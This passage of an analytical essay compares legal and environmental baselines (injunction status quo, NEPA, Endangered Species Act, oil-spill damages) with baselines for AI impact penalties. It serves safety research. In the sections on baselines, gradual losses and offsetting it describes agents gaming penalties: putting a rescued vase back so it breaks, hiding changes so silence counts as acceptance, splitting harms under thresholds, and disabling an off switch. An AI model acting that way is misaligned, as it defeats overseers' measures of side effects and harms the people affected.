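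Thornberry declined to decide the case by choosing which date's state of affairs to preserve. "There is always a status quo," Thornberry wrote, and a court should protect it only when the court could not otherwise give a meaningful decision after trial. If the existing state of affairs is itself causing irreparable injury, a judge may alter it by returning to the last uncontested status quo, ordering someone to act, or letting a party take a step that will minimize the injury.

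This reasoning favoured protecting the trees over the lake. If the canal's supporters won at trial, the government could refill the lake, and its wildlife had taken only a few years to develop. New trees would take decades to replace the old ones. The Fifth Circuit sent the case back for the district judge to reconsider and warned that the injunction might have been causing irreparable injury instead of preventing it.

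An agent operating the dam would have faced the same difficulty. The injunction kept the water level constant, but the trees kept dying. Under an inaction baseline starting in September 1971, the lake stays at 18 feet and the trees die. An agent that drained the lake would be penalised for the lost boating, and if the deviation measure counted only losses, the agent would get no credit for the surviving forest. Under a starting-state baseline from the same day, the living trees are part of the baseline, so each death counts against the agent. That baseline does better here, although it led agents in the sushi experiment to take a customer's food.

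A judge who sees that a baseline is causing harm can abandon it, but the penalty formula has no step for doing so. Krakovna and colleagues think a baseline should follow the default, good or bad. That view is harder to defend when the agent controls the dam, because the default is then a decision to leave the gates shut.

### Two status quos at once

Members of O Centro Espirita Beneficiente Uniao do Vegetal drink hoasca as a sacrament. The tea contains DMT, a hallucinogen that US law bans. After officials seized a shipment, the group sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a 1993 law that requires the federal government to have a compelling reason for substantially burdening someone's religious practice. A district judge ordered the government not to interfere with the group's ceremonies until trial.

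Whether that order preserved the status quo depended on what was happening before the seizure. For Murphy, the status quo was enforcement of the drug laws. The group had been importing tea for some time, but had described it on import forms as a herbal tea or extract and told members to keep quiet about the ceremonies. Murphy argued that when one side hides what it is doing, a court should take the status quo from the time when everyone knew, or should have known, the material facts. Otherwise people could create a status quo in secret and then ask a judge to protect it.

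Seymour saw two status quos. The group had been holding its ceremonies, and the government had been enforcing the law since it found out about them. Each side contested what the other was doing, and a court could not preserve one status quo without disturbing the other. Seymour would therefore have given the status quo no special weight and considered any change to it as part of the balance of harms.

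McConnell accepted that the injunction changed the status quo but thought the plaintiffs had met the higher burden. The government had conceded that the ban seriously burdened a sincere religious practice, while the evidence that the tea endangered members or would reach other users was evenly balanced. The Tenth Circuit upheld the injunction by eight votes to five, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in 2006 because the government had not shown a compelling reason to ban the group's use of the tea.

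Thirteen experienced judges with the same evidence disagreed about what they would be preserving. The disagreement did not change the outcome for the plaintiffs, but it would have mattered in a closer case, because an order that changes the status quo needs stronger support than one that keeps it.

### The case against the rule

Seymour cited Thomas Lee's *Preliminary Injunctions and the Status Quo* (Washington and Lee Law Review, vol. 58, issue 1, 2001) in arguing that the majority had departed from the approach of other courts. Lannetti (2015), in *The "Test"--Or Lack Thereof--For Issuance of Virginia Temporary Injunctions*, draws on Lee to distinguish two groups of courts. Some treat preserving the status quo as an abstract description of what injunctions are for, while others demand more from a plaintiff who wants to change it. Only the second group has to fix the date that defines the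 status quo, because the burden of proof depends on it.

Two Supreme Court justices have since doubted that courts can choose the date consistently. In *United States v. Texas* (2024), a dispute over a state immigration law, Justice Barrett called the status quo a "tricky metric" because there was no settled way to define it. *Justice Kavanaugh's Concurrence in Labrador v. Poe*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, includes the remark in its discussion of an opinion that Barrett joined a few weeks later.

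*Labrador v. Poe* concerned a 2023 Idaho law restricting gender-transition treatments for minors. A district judge blocked the whole law on December 26, 2023, six days before it was to take effect, and the court of appeals refused to suspend that order. In April, the Supreme Court (2024) allowed Idaho to enforce the law while the appeal continued, except against the treatments the two young plaintiffs had asked for.

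In a separate opinion, Justice Kavanaugh asked what the status quo would be in a case about a new law, and listed four candidates:

1. the situation before the legislature passed the law
2. the situation after it passed the law, but before any court blocked it
3. the situation after a district court ruled on a preliminary injunction
4. the situation after a court of appeals ruled on an injunction or a stay, which is an order suspending another court's order

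In Idaho, doctors could lawfully provide the treatments at the first point, and the injunction kept the treatments lawful at the third and fourth. The second point is ambiguous even with a precise date, because the law had passed but was not yet in force. A judge could describe the status quo at that point as either a ban or doctors' continuing practice.

Kavanaugh considered each candidate for the status quo defensible but found no principled reason to use the same one in every case about a new law. Always choosing the situation before the law would lead courts to block some plainly constitutional laws for years, while always choosing the situation after it passed would force people to obey some plainly unconstitutional ones for just as long. When both sides face serious harm, Kavanaugh would have the Court consider who is likely to win. Only two justices signed the opinion, so it does not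 bind lower courts.

McConnell had used new laws to make the opposite point. He treated the situation before the law as the obvious baseline, and took judges' rulings as proof that they already give the status quo independent weight. Judges often block a new statute that restricts an existing freedom, but almost never one that officials have enforced for decades. The harm to a person's rights is presumably the same in both cases, so comparing harms alone cannot explain the difference.

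Kavanaugh's argument is stronger where no earlier arrangement settled the disputed point, as often happens with legislation. McConnell's approach works well where an arrangement did exist, such as a path that two neighbours shared for 20 years. An agent's deployment can resemble either case, because the agent may inherit a routine that everyone accepts or arrive during a dispute about what the routine should be.

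Some critics would drop the status quo altogether. Lannetti, a Virginia trial judge, proposes a test that courts can apply without identifying the status quo. It keeps the four factors from *Winter* but requires the plaintiff to show a better than 50% chance of winning and a better than 50% chance of suffering irreparable harm before trial.

But a judge still needs a baseline to decide what counts as harm. If the group must stop drinking hoasca, it has either lost an established practice or failed to obtain an exemption it never had, depending on the baseline. The duck hunters valued the first kind of loss more than four times as highly as the second. If the legal test leaves out the status quo, judges choose a baseline when they measure harm, and they don't have to state that choice openly.

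### One heating system, four baselines

A heating example shows how the legal baseline differs from the three used in AI. An agent takes over a building's heating at 9:00. The thermostat is set to 20°C, but the rooms are still at 18°C after a cold night. They reach 20°C by 10:00, when the agent lowers the setting to 17°C to save energy. By 11:00 the rooms have cooled to 17°C, and a tenant objects. The agent can change the setting once a minute and has left it alone since 10:00.

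The starting-state baseline is the building at 9:00, with rooms at 18°C. In the inaction baseline, the setting never changed and the rooms are at 20°C. The agent did nothing at its last step, at 10:59, so the stepwise inaction baseline matches the actual world, at 17°C.

Read literally, the last uncontested status is 17°C, because the rooms were at that temperature just before the tenant first objected at 11:00. Murphy's point about concealment rules out that reading if the tenant learned of the change only by feeling cold. In that case, the last arrangement the tenant knew about and accepted was heating to 20°C, and an order to turn the thermostat back up would restore it.

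If the penalty is proportional to the difference in room temperature, only the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to do what the tenant asks. At 11:00 the deviation is 1 degree from the starting state, 3 from the inaction baseline and 0 from the stepwise baseline. If the agent complies and the rooms return to 20°C, the deviation from the starting state grows to 2 degrees, while the deviation from the inaction baseline falls to 0. Under the stepwise baseline, with rollouts that follow the rooms until they settle, turning the heating up counts as a new change of about 3 degrees. The agent has already been penalized for making the tenant cold, and would be penalized again for correcting it.

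In this version, the inaction baseline and the legal one agree. They can come apart without any change to the temperatures:

| What else is true | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | Last uncontested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the tenant about the change | 18°C | 20°C | 17°C | 20°C |
| The tenant agreed last month to 17°C from 10:00 | 18°C | 20°C | 17°C | 17°C |
| For years, a caretaker lowered the setting to 17°C at 10:00 and nobody complained | 18°C | 20°C | 17°C | 17°C |

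The columns for the AI baselines never change, because they depend only on the agent's actions and on what would physically have followed from doing nothing. The last column depends on what people knew and accepted. Armstrong and Levinstein's original version of the inaction baseline, in which nobody ever switches the agent on, does better in the third case, because the caretaker would still have been in charge and would have lowered the setting. But that right answer comes from a prediction of the caretaker's behaviour, and the baseline would not reflect the tenant's agreement if that agreement applied only to the new system.

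Courts don't always preserve the legal baseline either. If the tenant is frail and a cold room is dangerous, a judge who follows Thornberry can order more heat even in the second and third cases, because the accepted arrangement is itself causing irreparable injury.

### Accepted is not the same as entitled

The law's baseline depends only partly on who was entitled to what. An earlier Tenth Circuit decision, *SCFC ILC v. Visa USA* (1991), defines the status quo by the parties' actual relationship, whether or not it matches their legal rights. If a landlord has openly kept the rooms at 15°C for years and the tenant has never complained, the status quo is 15°C, even if the lease requires 20°C.

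Murphy defended that approach by arguing that the alternative would count the same rights twice. A court already asks who is likely to win. If it also defined the status quo by the parties' rights, the likely winner would benefit from those rights on the merits and again through a lighter burden of proof. Seymour replied that the status quo was the group's actual practice, whatever its rights. Both judges therefore treated the status quo as a question of fact, though they disagreed about the facts.

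Entitlement decides the merits, and it can also affect the baseline when someone gained an advantage by wrongdoing. McConnell quotes an old Texas rule that a court won't normally transfer land from one party to another before trial, unless the person holding it took it by force or fraud. An AI version of the legal test would therefore need separate records of what the people affected had knowingly accepted and what the agent had permission to do. The lists in SABench provide something like the record of permissions, but none of the three AI baselines includes a record of what people had accepted.

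A designer could express part of the legal rule in the notation of Krakovna and colleagues:

$$s'_t = s_t^{(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the last moment at which the people affected knew about and accepted the state of affairs, and the baseline assumes that the agent takes only no-ops after that. The inaction baseline sets $\tau$ to 0, so it never includes the agent's past changes, however long people have lived with them. The stepwise inaction baseline sets $\tau$ to $t-1$, so it includes each change one step later, before anyone has had time to object. Under the legal rule, a change would enter the baseline once the people affected had accepted it.

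The formula leaves out two things that judges can handle. The first is a condition of action, where the status quo is an ongoing routine. If the agent had skipped the caretaker's usual reduction, the rooms would have stayed at 20°C. Every choice of $\tau$ would then give 20°C, although the accepted routine leads to 17°C. The second is a dispute over only some of the agent's changes. Suppose an agent breaks a cup and then moves a chair, and the owner objects only to the broken cup. The cup requires a $\tau$ before the breakage, while the chair requires one after the move. A court can deal with the cup alone, but a penalty that covers the whole room would need a separate $\tau$ for each change, and perhaps for each person.

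Training would also reward an agent for exploiting the new baseline. If silence counted as acceptance, the agent could reduce its penalty by making changes at night or describing them vaguely, much as the group's import forms described hoasca as herbal tea. Murphy addressed this by asking what people should have known, which a judge can work out afterward from letters and testimony. A designer would have to estimate it for every change, including many too small for anyone to notice.

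People also disagree with one another. If one tenant has always complained at 20°C and another at 17°C, the building has never had an uncontested temperature. Seymour would have compared the harm each tenant would suffer. Under that approach, the agent would need a measure of harm before it could set a baseline.

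## How do environmental regulators set a baseline?

Judges usually settle on a baseline after a dispute has begun, but environmental regulators work from definitions that lawmakers or agencies wrote before anyone knew which river or marsh they would apply to. The designer of an impact penalty is in much the same position as the people who wrote those definitions. Three American definitions and one European one show how differently people can define "the world as it would otherwise be".

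### The no-action alternative

A US agency that prepares an environmental impact statement under NEPA compares the proposed project with several alternatives, including no action. It forecasts what would happen in the area under each option. The no-action forecast works like an inaction baseline, except that officials weigh the differences between the forecasts themselves instead of putting them into a formula.

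The duty used to rest mainly on *Regulations For Implementing The Procedural Provisions Of The National Environmental Policy Act* (1978), issued by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. The Council withdrew these rules effective April 2025, and agencies now follow their own procedures. The no-action alternative is still required because Congress wrote it into the Act in 2023. Neither the Act nor the rules defined "environmental baseline", although NEPA practitioners use the term regularly, according to a Department of Energy glossary (2025).

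If someone proposes a new bridge, "no action" means that nobody builds it. In guidance from 1981, the Council said that for programmes already under way, such as a forest management plan, "no action" means continuing with the current plan. The Council also told agencies to forecast how other people would respond. If refusing permission for a railway would lead someone to build a road, the no-action forecast has to include the road and its lorries.

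A no-op fits only the first meaning. The second resembles Judge Murphy's "condition of action", in which the status quo is an ongoing routine.

But a baseline of carrying on as before can hide harm, as disputes over dam licences show. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses private hydroelectric dams for decades at a time. When a licence runs out, "no action" could mean that the dam stops running. For two dams in Oregon, the Commission instead defined it as continued operation under the original licences, with no new environmental protection (*American Rivers v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*). The D.C. Circuit accepted the same approach for a project in Maine in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2000).

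The paper company in *Conservation Law Foundation* wanted to run its project much as it had for 50 years, with a few environmental improvements. The Interior Department wanted it to release at least 350 to 500 cubic feet of water per second into a channel where the company planned no increase. The company's plan was a modest gain for the environment compared with the old licence, but it would have been a large loss compared with an undammed river. The Commission's choice of existing conditions as the baseline is defensible, because the dam would normally keep running on yearly extensions if the Commission did nothing. But it meant that the baseline for the next licence included 50 years of damage.

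The Supreme Court has since made choices like this harder to challenge. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a lower court had faulted the study of an 88-mile railway in Utah for paying too little attention to the oil wells and refineries the railway would serve. The Court held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to its reasonable decisions about the scope of its study. An agency must still forecast what would happen without the project, but it can now leave more of the project's consequences out of the forecast it compares with that baseline.

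### Baselines that keep moving

Under the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, a developer must describe the current state of the environment and outline how it would probably evolve without the project. The outline needs to cover only natural changes the developer can assess with reasonable effort from the available information. The developer therefore reports both a starting-state baseline and a limited inaction baseline.

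Suppose a marsh has 1,000 birds and loses 20 a year to erosion. A proposed road would leave 700 birds after ten years. That is 300 fewer than today, but 800 would remain without the road, so the road accounts for only 100 of the loss. Officials see both figures and know how much of the result depends on the erosion forecast. A penalty needs a single number, but a designer could record both and treat a wide gap as a reason to check the forecast.

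US law on oil spills uses a hypothetical baseline, which the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, defines as the condition of natural resources and services "that would have existed had the incident not occurred". A service is something a resource provides, such as swimming at a beach. The Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a presentation on assessing such damage, stresses that the baseline can differ from the condition before the spill. The aim is to return the resource to its baseline and compensate the public for what it loses in the meantime.

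If $b_t$ is the number of birds there would have been in year $t$ and $x_t$ is the number there actually are, a simple measure of the loss is

$$\text{interim loss} = \sum_{t=k}^{T} (b_t - x_t)$$

where $k$ is the year of the spill and $T$ is the year in which the birds have recovered. Suppose that nobody builds the road and a spill in year 5 kills 400 birds:

| Year | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
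| Birds without the spill | 900 | 880 | 860 | 840 |
| Birds after the spill | 500 | 620 | 740 | 840 |
| Shortfall | 400 | 260 | 120 | 0 |

The loss is 780 bird-years. If officials had frozen the baseline at the 900 birds alive just before the spill, they would still have counted a shortfall of 60 birds in year 8 and made the polluter pay for losses caused by erosion. Real assessments often measure habitat instead of counting animals, and give later years less weight.

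In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the spill baseline is $s'_t = s_t^{(k)}$, where the hypothetical world branches off just before the incident and stays separate from then on. The damage therefore never becomes part of the baseline, whereas under the stepwise inaction baseline it does so one step later. But somebody has to identify the incident, which is easy when a tanker runs aground and much harder when an agent takes thousands of small actions.

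Spill law also offers a way to estimate a baseline without simulating the world. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows four kinds of evidence: historical data, reference data, control data and data on incremental changes, such as the number of dead animals. A company that puts a heating agent into 100 buildings could do something similar by leaving ten comparable buildings without one. The ten would have the same weather, and their tenants would have much the same habits. This comparison works only after the fact, and only for effects that stay inside a building, so it suits an audit better than a decision about the next action.

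### What an agency cannot change

The Endangered Species Act gives the baseline more legal force than NEPA does. NEPA lets an agency go ahead with a harmful project once it has studied the harm, but section 7 of the Act requires the agency to make sure that its action is not likely to jeopardise a protected species. To do this, the agency consults the US Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), which sets out its conclusion in a biological opinion.

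The eCFR defines the environmental baseline as the condition of the species or its critical habitat in the affected area, without the consequences of the proposed action. It includes:

- the past and present effects of everything people have done in the area
- the expected effects of federal projects that have already been through consultation
- the effects of state and private actions taking place at the same time as the consultation
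- the effects of federal activities and facilities that the agency has no discretion to modify

The last item keeps an agency from being held responsible for effects it couldn't have changed. If Congress ordered a dam and the agency has no power to remove it, the dam will block fish whichever operating plan the agency chooses. NOAA, the parent body of NMFS, drew up principles for dams run by the Army Corps of Engineers. These principles include both the past and continuing future effects of such structures in the baseline.

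An impact penalty could usefully take account of an agent's discretion. A kitchen robot that cannot turn off the stove should not be penalized for the heat. But an agent that can open a dam's gates would be penalized for the effects of keeping them shut, effects that a no-op baseline misses. It is hard to decide how much discretion an agent has, and the agencies that run the dams of the Pacific Northwest have spent more than two decades in court over that question.

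### The Columbia River dams

The Ninth Circuit's *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008) concerned federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers. Young salmon and steelhead trout must pass several of them on the way to the sea. Screens steer some fish away from the turbines and barges carry others around the dams, but many die. Thirteen of the area's species were listed as protected.

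In 2000, NMFS concluded that running the dams as proposed would jeopardise eight of the species, but that other measures, including hatcheries and habitat work elsewhere, would prevent this. A district judge rejected the opinion in 2003, partly because nobody had shown that some of the measures were reasonably certain to happen. NMFS then wrote a new opinion for 2004 to 2014 and found no jeopardy. It reached this finding by changing its analysis, without pointing to any improvement in the condition of the fish or in the effects of the dams.

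The new baseline included the dams, all past and present effects of running them, and operations that NMFS classed as nondiscretionary. NMFS thought that some irrigation, flood control and power generation followed automatically from the dams' existence. It also devised a "reference operation", a hypothetical way of running the dams that it considered the best possible for the fish. It compared the proposed plan with this reference, and looked at the wider condition of the fish only if the plan was appreciably worse.

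The Ninth Circuit rejected the opinion. Judge Thomas, writing for the court, reasoned that Congress had required the agencies to control floods and produce power, but had left them discretion over how to do so and how much power to produce. The dams' existence therefore belonged in the baseline, but their operation had to count as part of the action under review. NMFS admitted that it had adopted the reference operation to avoid working out exactly where the agencies' discretion ended.

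Thomas also objected to the comparison itself. If an agency must avoid only plans that are appreciably worse than the baseline, it can destroy a species gradually through a series of modest steps. Thomas called this a "slow slide into oblivion" and one of the evils the Act was meant to prevent. He said NMFS should have added the plan's effects to the already poor condition of the fish and asked whether the total would put them in jeopardy. It should also have considered their chances of recovery, since a species can survive long after it has lost any chance of recovering.

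NMFS had protested that this approach would hold an agency responsible for everybody's past damage and block every federal project once a species was in trouble. Thomas replied that to jeopardise something means to cause a new risk. An agency may still act when a species is in trouble, but only if it leaves the species no worse off.

A simplified version in symbols brings out the difference. Let $p_0$ be a species' chance of survival and recovery without the plan, $p_1$ its chance with the plan, and $p^*$ the level below which it is in jeopardy. The two tests flag a plan when

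$$\begin{aligned}
\text{NMFS in 2004:} \quad & p_0 - p_1 > \varepsilon \\
\text{Ninth Circuit:} \quad & p_1 < p_0 \ \text{ and } \ p_1 < p^*
\end{aligned}$$

where $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the smallest drop that counts as appreciable. Suppose the chance starts at 80%, the danger level is 60%, and a drop must exceed 5 percentage points to count. If each of ten successive plans lowers the chance by 3 points, the first test never flags any of them. The second flags the seventh plan, which takes the chance from 62% to 59%, and every plan after it. Each approved plan becomes part of the baseline for the next one under both tests. In the first, its damage then disappears from view. In the second, its damage brings the next plan closer to the limit.

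The reference operation also shows how a default policy can fail as a baseline. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline to represent a safe policy, and Chen wants the default fixed in advance. NMFS fixed its reference before the ten years of operation began and described it as the safest regime available. Neither safeguard worked, because NMFS had first excluded harmful operations from the action under review.

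The dispute is ongoing. In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2026), Judge Simon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon noted that the court had found fault with every opinion challenged in the lawsuit since 2000. The latest, from 2020, again used a novel approach and found no jeopardy. According to *Endangered Species Act Evolving* (2026), an overview by the law firm Nossaman LLP, NMFS had put the dams' general operations in the baseline and measured only the proposed changes against it. In February 2026, Simon ordered the agencies to send more water over the dams instead of through the turbines while the case continues, and the government appealed in March.

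The government had argued that it needed to consider only the harm the plan itself would cause. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, Simon answered that the plan does more harm when climate change has already weakened the fish. An agent's effect can likewise depend on the condition of whatever it acts on, just as taking ten fish from a failing river has different consequences from taking ten from a healthy one.

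NMFS has defined the action under review too narrowly on the Yuba River as well as the Columbia. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found that the agency had wrongly left a water diversion out of its study of two Yuba dams, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yuba River Dams Need Second Look by Wildlife Agency, Court Says* (2026).

The definitions may soon change. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025) proposes a baseline "evaluated at the time of the proposed action", which would make it explicit that each proposal gets a new baseline. It would also add the word "ongoing" to the description of activities that count as baseline when an agency cannot modify them. Nossaman LLP reports that the agencies have told a court they expect to finish the rule by the end of 2026. The two species rules that the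 Service finalized in July dealt with other matters (Fortozo, 2026, *USFWS finalizes additional ESA reforms*), and the code still had the old baseline wording in August.

In a separate ruling on March 30, 2026, a federal court in California struck down the 2019 definition of "effects of the action", the other half of the comparison. The earlier definition, under which those effects "will be added to the environmental baseline", applies again until the agencies replace it.

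### A hundred small losses

Thomas's warning can serve as a test for the stepwise inaction baseline, which absorbs each change one step after the agent makes it. Suppose an agent removes 1% of the remaining fish at every step, and the fish don't breed. After 100 steps, $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original stock is left, so about 63% has gone. Compare this with an agent that removes the same 63% in its first step and then stops. The charges below are shares of the original stock, with the weight $\beta$ set to 1:

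| Design | One loss of 63.4% | 100 losses of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, with a hard limit of 2% per step | Blocked | Allowed |
| Stepwise, charging only for losses beyond 2% per step | 0.614 | 0 |
| Stepwise, charging the square of each loss | 0.402 | 0.004 |
| Stepwise, charging in proportion to each loss | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Inaction baseline, charging in proportion at all 100 steps | 63.4 | 37.2 |
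| Hard limit of 2% below the original stock | Blocked | Blocked at step 3 |

The first two designs fail completely. The third nearly fails, because splitting the loss into small pieces cuts the penalty by a factor of more than 90. All three combine a baseline that restarts at every step with a rule that ignores or discounts small changes. NMFS did the same when it asked only whether a plan was appreciably worse than a baseline that already included the earlier damage.

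The fourth design passes this part of the test. When a charge is proportional to the loss, the small charges add up to the large one:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} (x_{t-1} - x_t) = x_0 - x_{100} = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.634$$

Here $x_t$ is the share of the original stock that remains after step $t$. The stepwise penalties that Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues tested are additive in this way, so the stepwise baseline does not by itself permit gradual loss. But a designer could easily introduce that flaw later by adding a threshold. Learned estimates of impact are noisy, which is a good reason to ignore very small deviations, and a rule that refers only large actions to a human for approval also contains a threshold.

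An additive penalty still falls short of what the Ninth Circuit asked for, because it penalizes each step of the decline but never increases as the danger grows. It even shrinks as the fish run out, since 1% of a smaller stock is fewer fish. The penalty is 0.01 for the first step and falls to 0.0037 by the hundredth, so it never stops an agent that earns a reward of 0.02 per step. Penalizing the percentage of the remaining stock taken would hold the penalty at 0.01 per step, which is still too small to stop the agent.

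### Fixed reference dates

One way to prevent repeated re-baselining is to fix the baseline date by law. The US Clean Air Act does this in areas where the air is still clean. The first application for a major permit fixes the baseline concentration of a pollutant, and the law allows a limited rise above it, called an increment. In most such areas, the annual average for sulphur dioxide may rise by up to 20 micrograms per cubic metre. Every later factory shares the same allowance. If each one adds 1 microgram at the same spot, the first 20 use it up, and the next cannot get a permit by arguing that 1 microgram is very little.

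A fixed baseline date can also protect the person whose conduct is under review. Landowners can sign agreements with the Fish and Wildlife Service to improve habitat for a protected species. The regulations reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* define the "baseline condition" as the state of the population or habitat when the owner signs, and the owner may generally return the land to that condition later. If the baseline rose with every improvement, each one would add to the owner's obligations, and the owner might choose not to make any. A stepwise penalty has a similar effect on an AI agent because it counts undoing the agent's own improvement as new damage.

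The inaction baseline is fixed at the day of deployment, but only while the agent stays in service. Suppose the operator installs a new version every ten steps and the baseline restarts each time. Each version removes 9.6% of the stock it inherits. No version would reach a limit of 10% per deployment, yet ten versions together would remove the same 63%. The biological opinions for the Columbia dams, which came every few years, created the same opportunity to reset the baseline. A designer who wants to prevent this should record the original date outside the agent and keep it through updates, retraining and changes of supplier.

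If a baseline with a fixed date also holds the fish at their original number, it repeats the sushi problem, since the agent would be penalized for deaths that disease or other people caused. Letting the hypothetical world run forward from that date, as in spill law, avoids this. But the forecast gets less reliable every year, and if the date was chosen decades ago, it may be impossible to restore the river to its condition on that date.

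### Adding up everyone's effects

Measuring from a fixed date reveals the total damage from one agent that takes many small steps, but not necessarily from 100 agents that each take one. Each agent's inaction baseline includes the damage the other 99 would have done anyway, so only its own small share counts against its limit, and no agent exceeds its limit.

NEPA practice dealt with this problem through cumulative-effects analysis. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Part 1508*, the definitions section of its 1978 rules, required agencies to consider a project's impact together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. Cumulative impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions. The rules also barred agencies from making a project look insignificant by breaking it into small parts.

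The Council withdrew these definitions along with the rest of its rules. The Act still requires agencies to study a project's reasonably foreseeable effects, but it does not separately require them to add those effects to the effects of other actions, and courts are less likely to require this after *Seven County*. The EU directive still requires developers to consider how a project's effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects. Species law uses the term "cumulative effects" more narrowly, for the effects of future state and private activities that are reasonably certain to occur, because its baseline already includes past damage and approved federal projects.

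An AI penalty could adopt the idea without charging an agent for what others have done. Let $D_t$ be the total loss since a fixed date, from all causes, and $\ell_t$ the further loss that the agent's next action would cause. The charge would be

$$\Phi(D_t + \ell_t) - \Phi(D_t)$$

where $\Phi$ (phi) is a function that rises more steeply as the total grows, such as the square. If the agent is the only cause of loss, the 100 small charges now add up to 0.402, exactly the charge for losing 63.4% at once. The hundredth step costs about 47 times as much as the first, although it removes fewer fish. And if other people have already taken half the stock, removing another 1% of the original number costs 0.0101 instead of 0.0001. The agent pays only for its own fish, but pays more for each because few are left. This fits the Ninth Circuit's instruction to ask what jeopardy an action might cause in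 its actual context, instead of working out the agency's share of the blame for the decline.

The formula also gives a sensible penalty for sustainable use. If the fish replace the missing 1% before the next step, the total loss returns to zero each time, and the total penalty for 100 catches is only 0.01. A proportional stepwise penalty without rollouts would add up to 1, as if the agent had emptied the river. To get the lower figure, the formula must let natural regrowth reduce $D_t$ without rewarding the agent for it.

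Somebody would have to keep the shared record of losses, and each agent would need to know what the others had done or were about to do. NEPA agencies could use public permit files for this, but companies that run competing agents have no equivalent. The steeper penalty also gives an agent that needs fish for its task a new incentive to stop other people from fishing, because doing so first would reduce the penalty on its own catch. An agent with no task still has nothing to gain from interfering, since it incurs no penalty by doing nothing.

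## When should undoing or offsetting an effect count in the agent's favour?

An agent that has emptied a river of fish can restock it, and most people would want its penalty to fall when it does. But a falling penalty can also reward an agent for destroying what its user wanted. AI researchers call both actions "offsetting" because both bring the world back towards the baseline. In environmental policy, however, the word means a gain in one place that makes up for damage in another.

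*Repair* means undoing damage the agent caused, such as mopping up coffee it spilled. *Compensation* leaves the damage in place and provides something good elsewhere. *Cancellation* undoes the result people wanted from the task. A good penalty would encourage repair, allow compensation within limits and never reward cancellation.

### The rescued vase

Cancellation is easiest to see in the Vase environment, a conveyor-belt simulation that Krakovna and colleagues built in 2018. A vase moves along the belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off and loses none for moving. Each episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should lift the vase off and then leave it alone.

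The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a safe vase counts as a deviation at every step it stays safe. Suppose the agent needs two steps to rescue the vase and then loses 1 point for every step the vase spends off the belt. If it leaves the vase safe for the remaining 18 steps, it nets 50 − 18 = 32 points. If it puts the vase back after 2 steps, it nets 50 − 2 = 48, and the vase breaks. A smaller penalty weight doesn't help, because with a weight of $\beta$ the totals are $50 - 18\beta$ and $50 - 2\beta$, and putting the vase back scores higher for every $\beta$ above zero.

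An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 in this world. With the inaction baseline, the result depended on the deviation measure:

| Deviation measure | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Put the vase back | Left it safe |
| Relative reachability, counting only losses | Put the vase back | Left it safe |
| Relative reachability, counting every difference | Put the vase back | Put the vase back |
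| Attainable utility, counting only losses | Sometimes left it safe | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, counting every difference | Put the vase back | Not tested |

Undiscounted reachability measures only whether the agent can get to a state, however long it takes. An agent that has saved a vase can still put it back and let it break, so it can reach every state it could have reached from the baseline. Its penalty is therefore zero, and it has no reason to put the vase back.

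Discounting brings the problem back because the states with a broken vase are now a few steps further away. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a state three steps further away is worth about 3% less, which is enough to make offsetting worthwhile for an agent that loses no reward by moving. Counting every difference also brings the problem back, because the safe vase makes states reachable that the baseline lacks, and the penalty treats those gains as damage. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to training that probably hadn't converged.

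The measures that avoided this problem have other flaws. When the same team tested whether agents would disable an off switch, the agent penalised by undiscounted relative reachability, counting only losses, did disable it under the inaction baseline. Undiscounted unreachability passed both tests, but it gives an agent the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Any measure that ignores reversible changes also gives an agent no reason to tidy up a mess that somebody else could clear.

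### The open door

The agent left the vase safe under every penalty that used the stepwise inaction baseline. That baseline includes the rescue one step later, so the agent would gain nothing by putting the vase back.

The agent also gains nothing from repair, as a second example from Krakovna and colleagues shows. An agent must open the front door of a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should close the door behind it.

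Suppose a broken vase counts as one unit of deviation. With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 1 when it opens the door, and the coming breakage then becomes part of the baseline. If only losses count, closing the door takes time and doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. If every difference counts, closing the door adds another penalty of 1, just as the heating agent would be penalized a second time if it warmed the tenant's rooms again.

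The inaction baseline handles the door well. It compares the outcome with one in which the agent stayed at home and the vase is whole, so an agent that leaves the door open is penalised for the broken vase at every later step. This baseline fails with the conveyor belt, however, and the other baseline has the opposite result in each case.

Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The open door is a means of getting to the store, while the safe vase is the purpose of the rescue. Lindner and colleagues attribute the problem to how designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards the event that marks completion, such as lifting the vase off the belt, and assigns no reward to the consequences that made the task worth doing. The penalty then treats those consequences as impact.

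Naiff and Goel think a short-term incentive to undo effects is often desirable and seldom very harmful. Reversing an old change is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

### Paying for results that last

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues suggested keeping the inaction baseline and changing the reward. The designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is safe, rather than once for the rescue. If each safe step earns 3 points, less a penalty of 1, the agent earns 36 points by leaving the vase safe for 18 steps and only 4 by putting it back after 2. They accept that no task reward can cover everything an agent should avoid. But they think it reasonable to ask the designer to specify which effects belong to the task, because that is part of saying what the agent should do.

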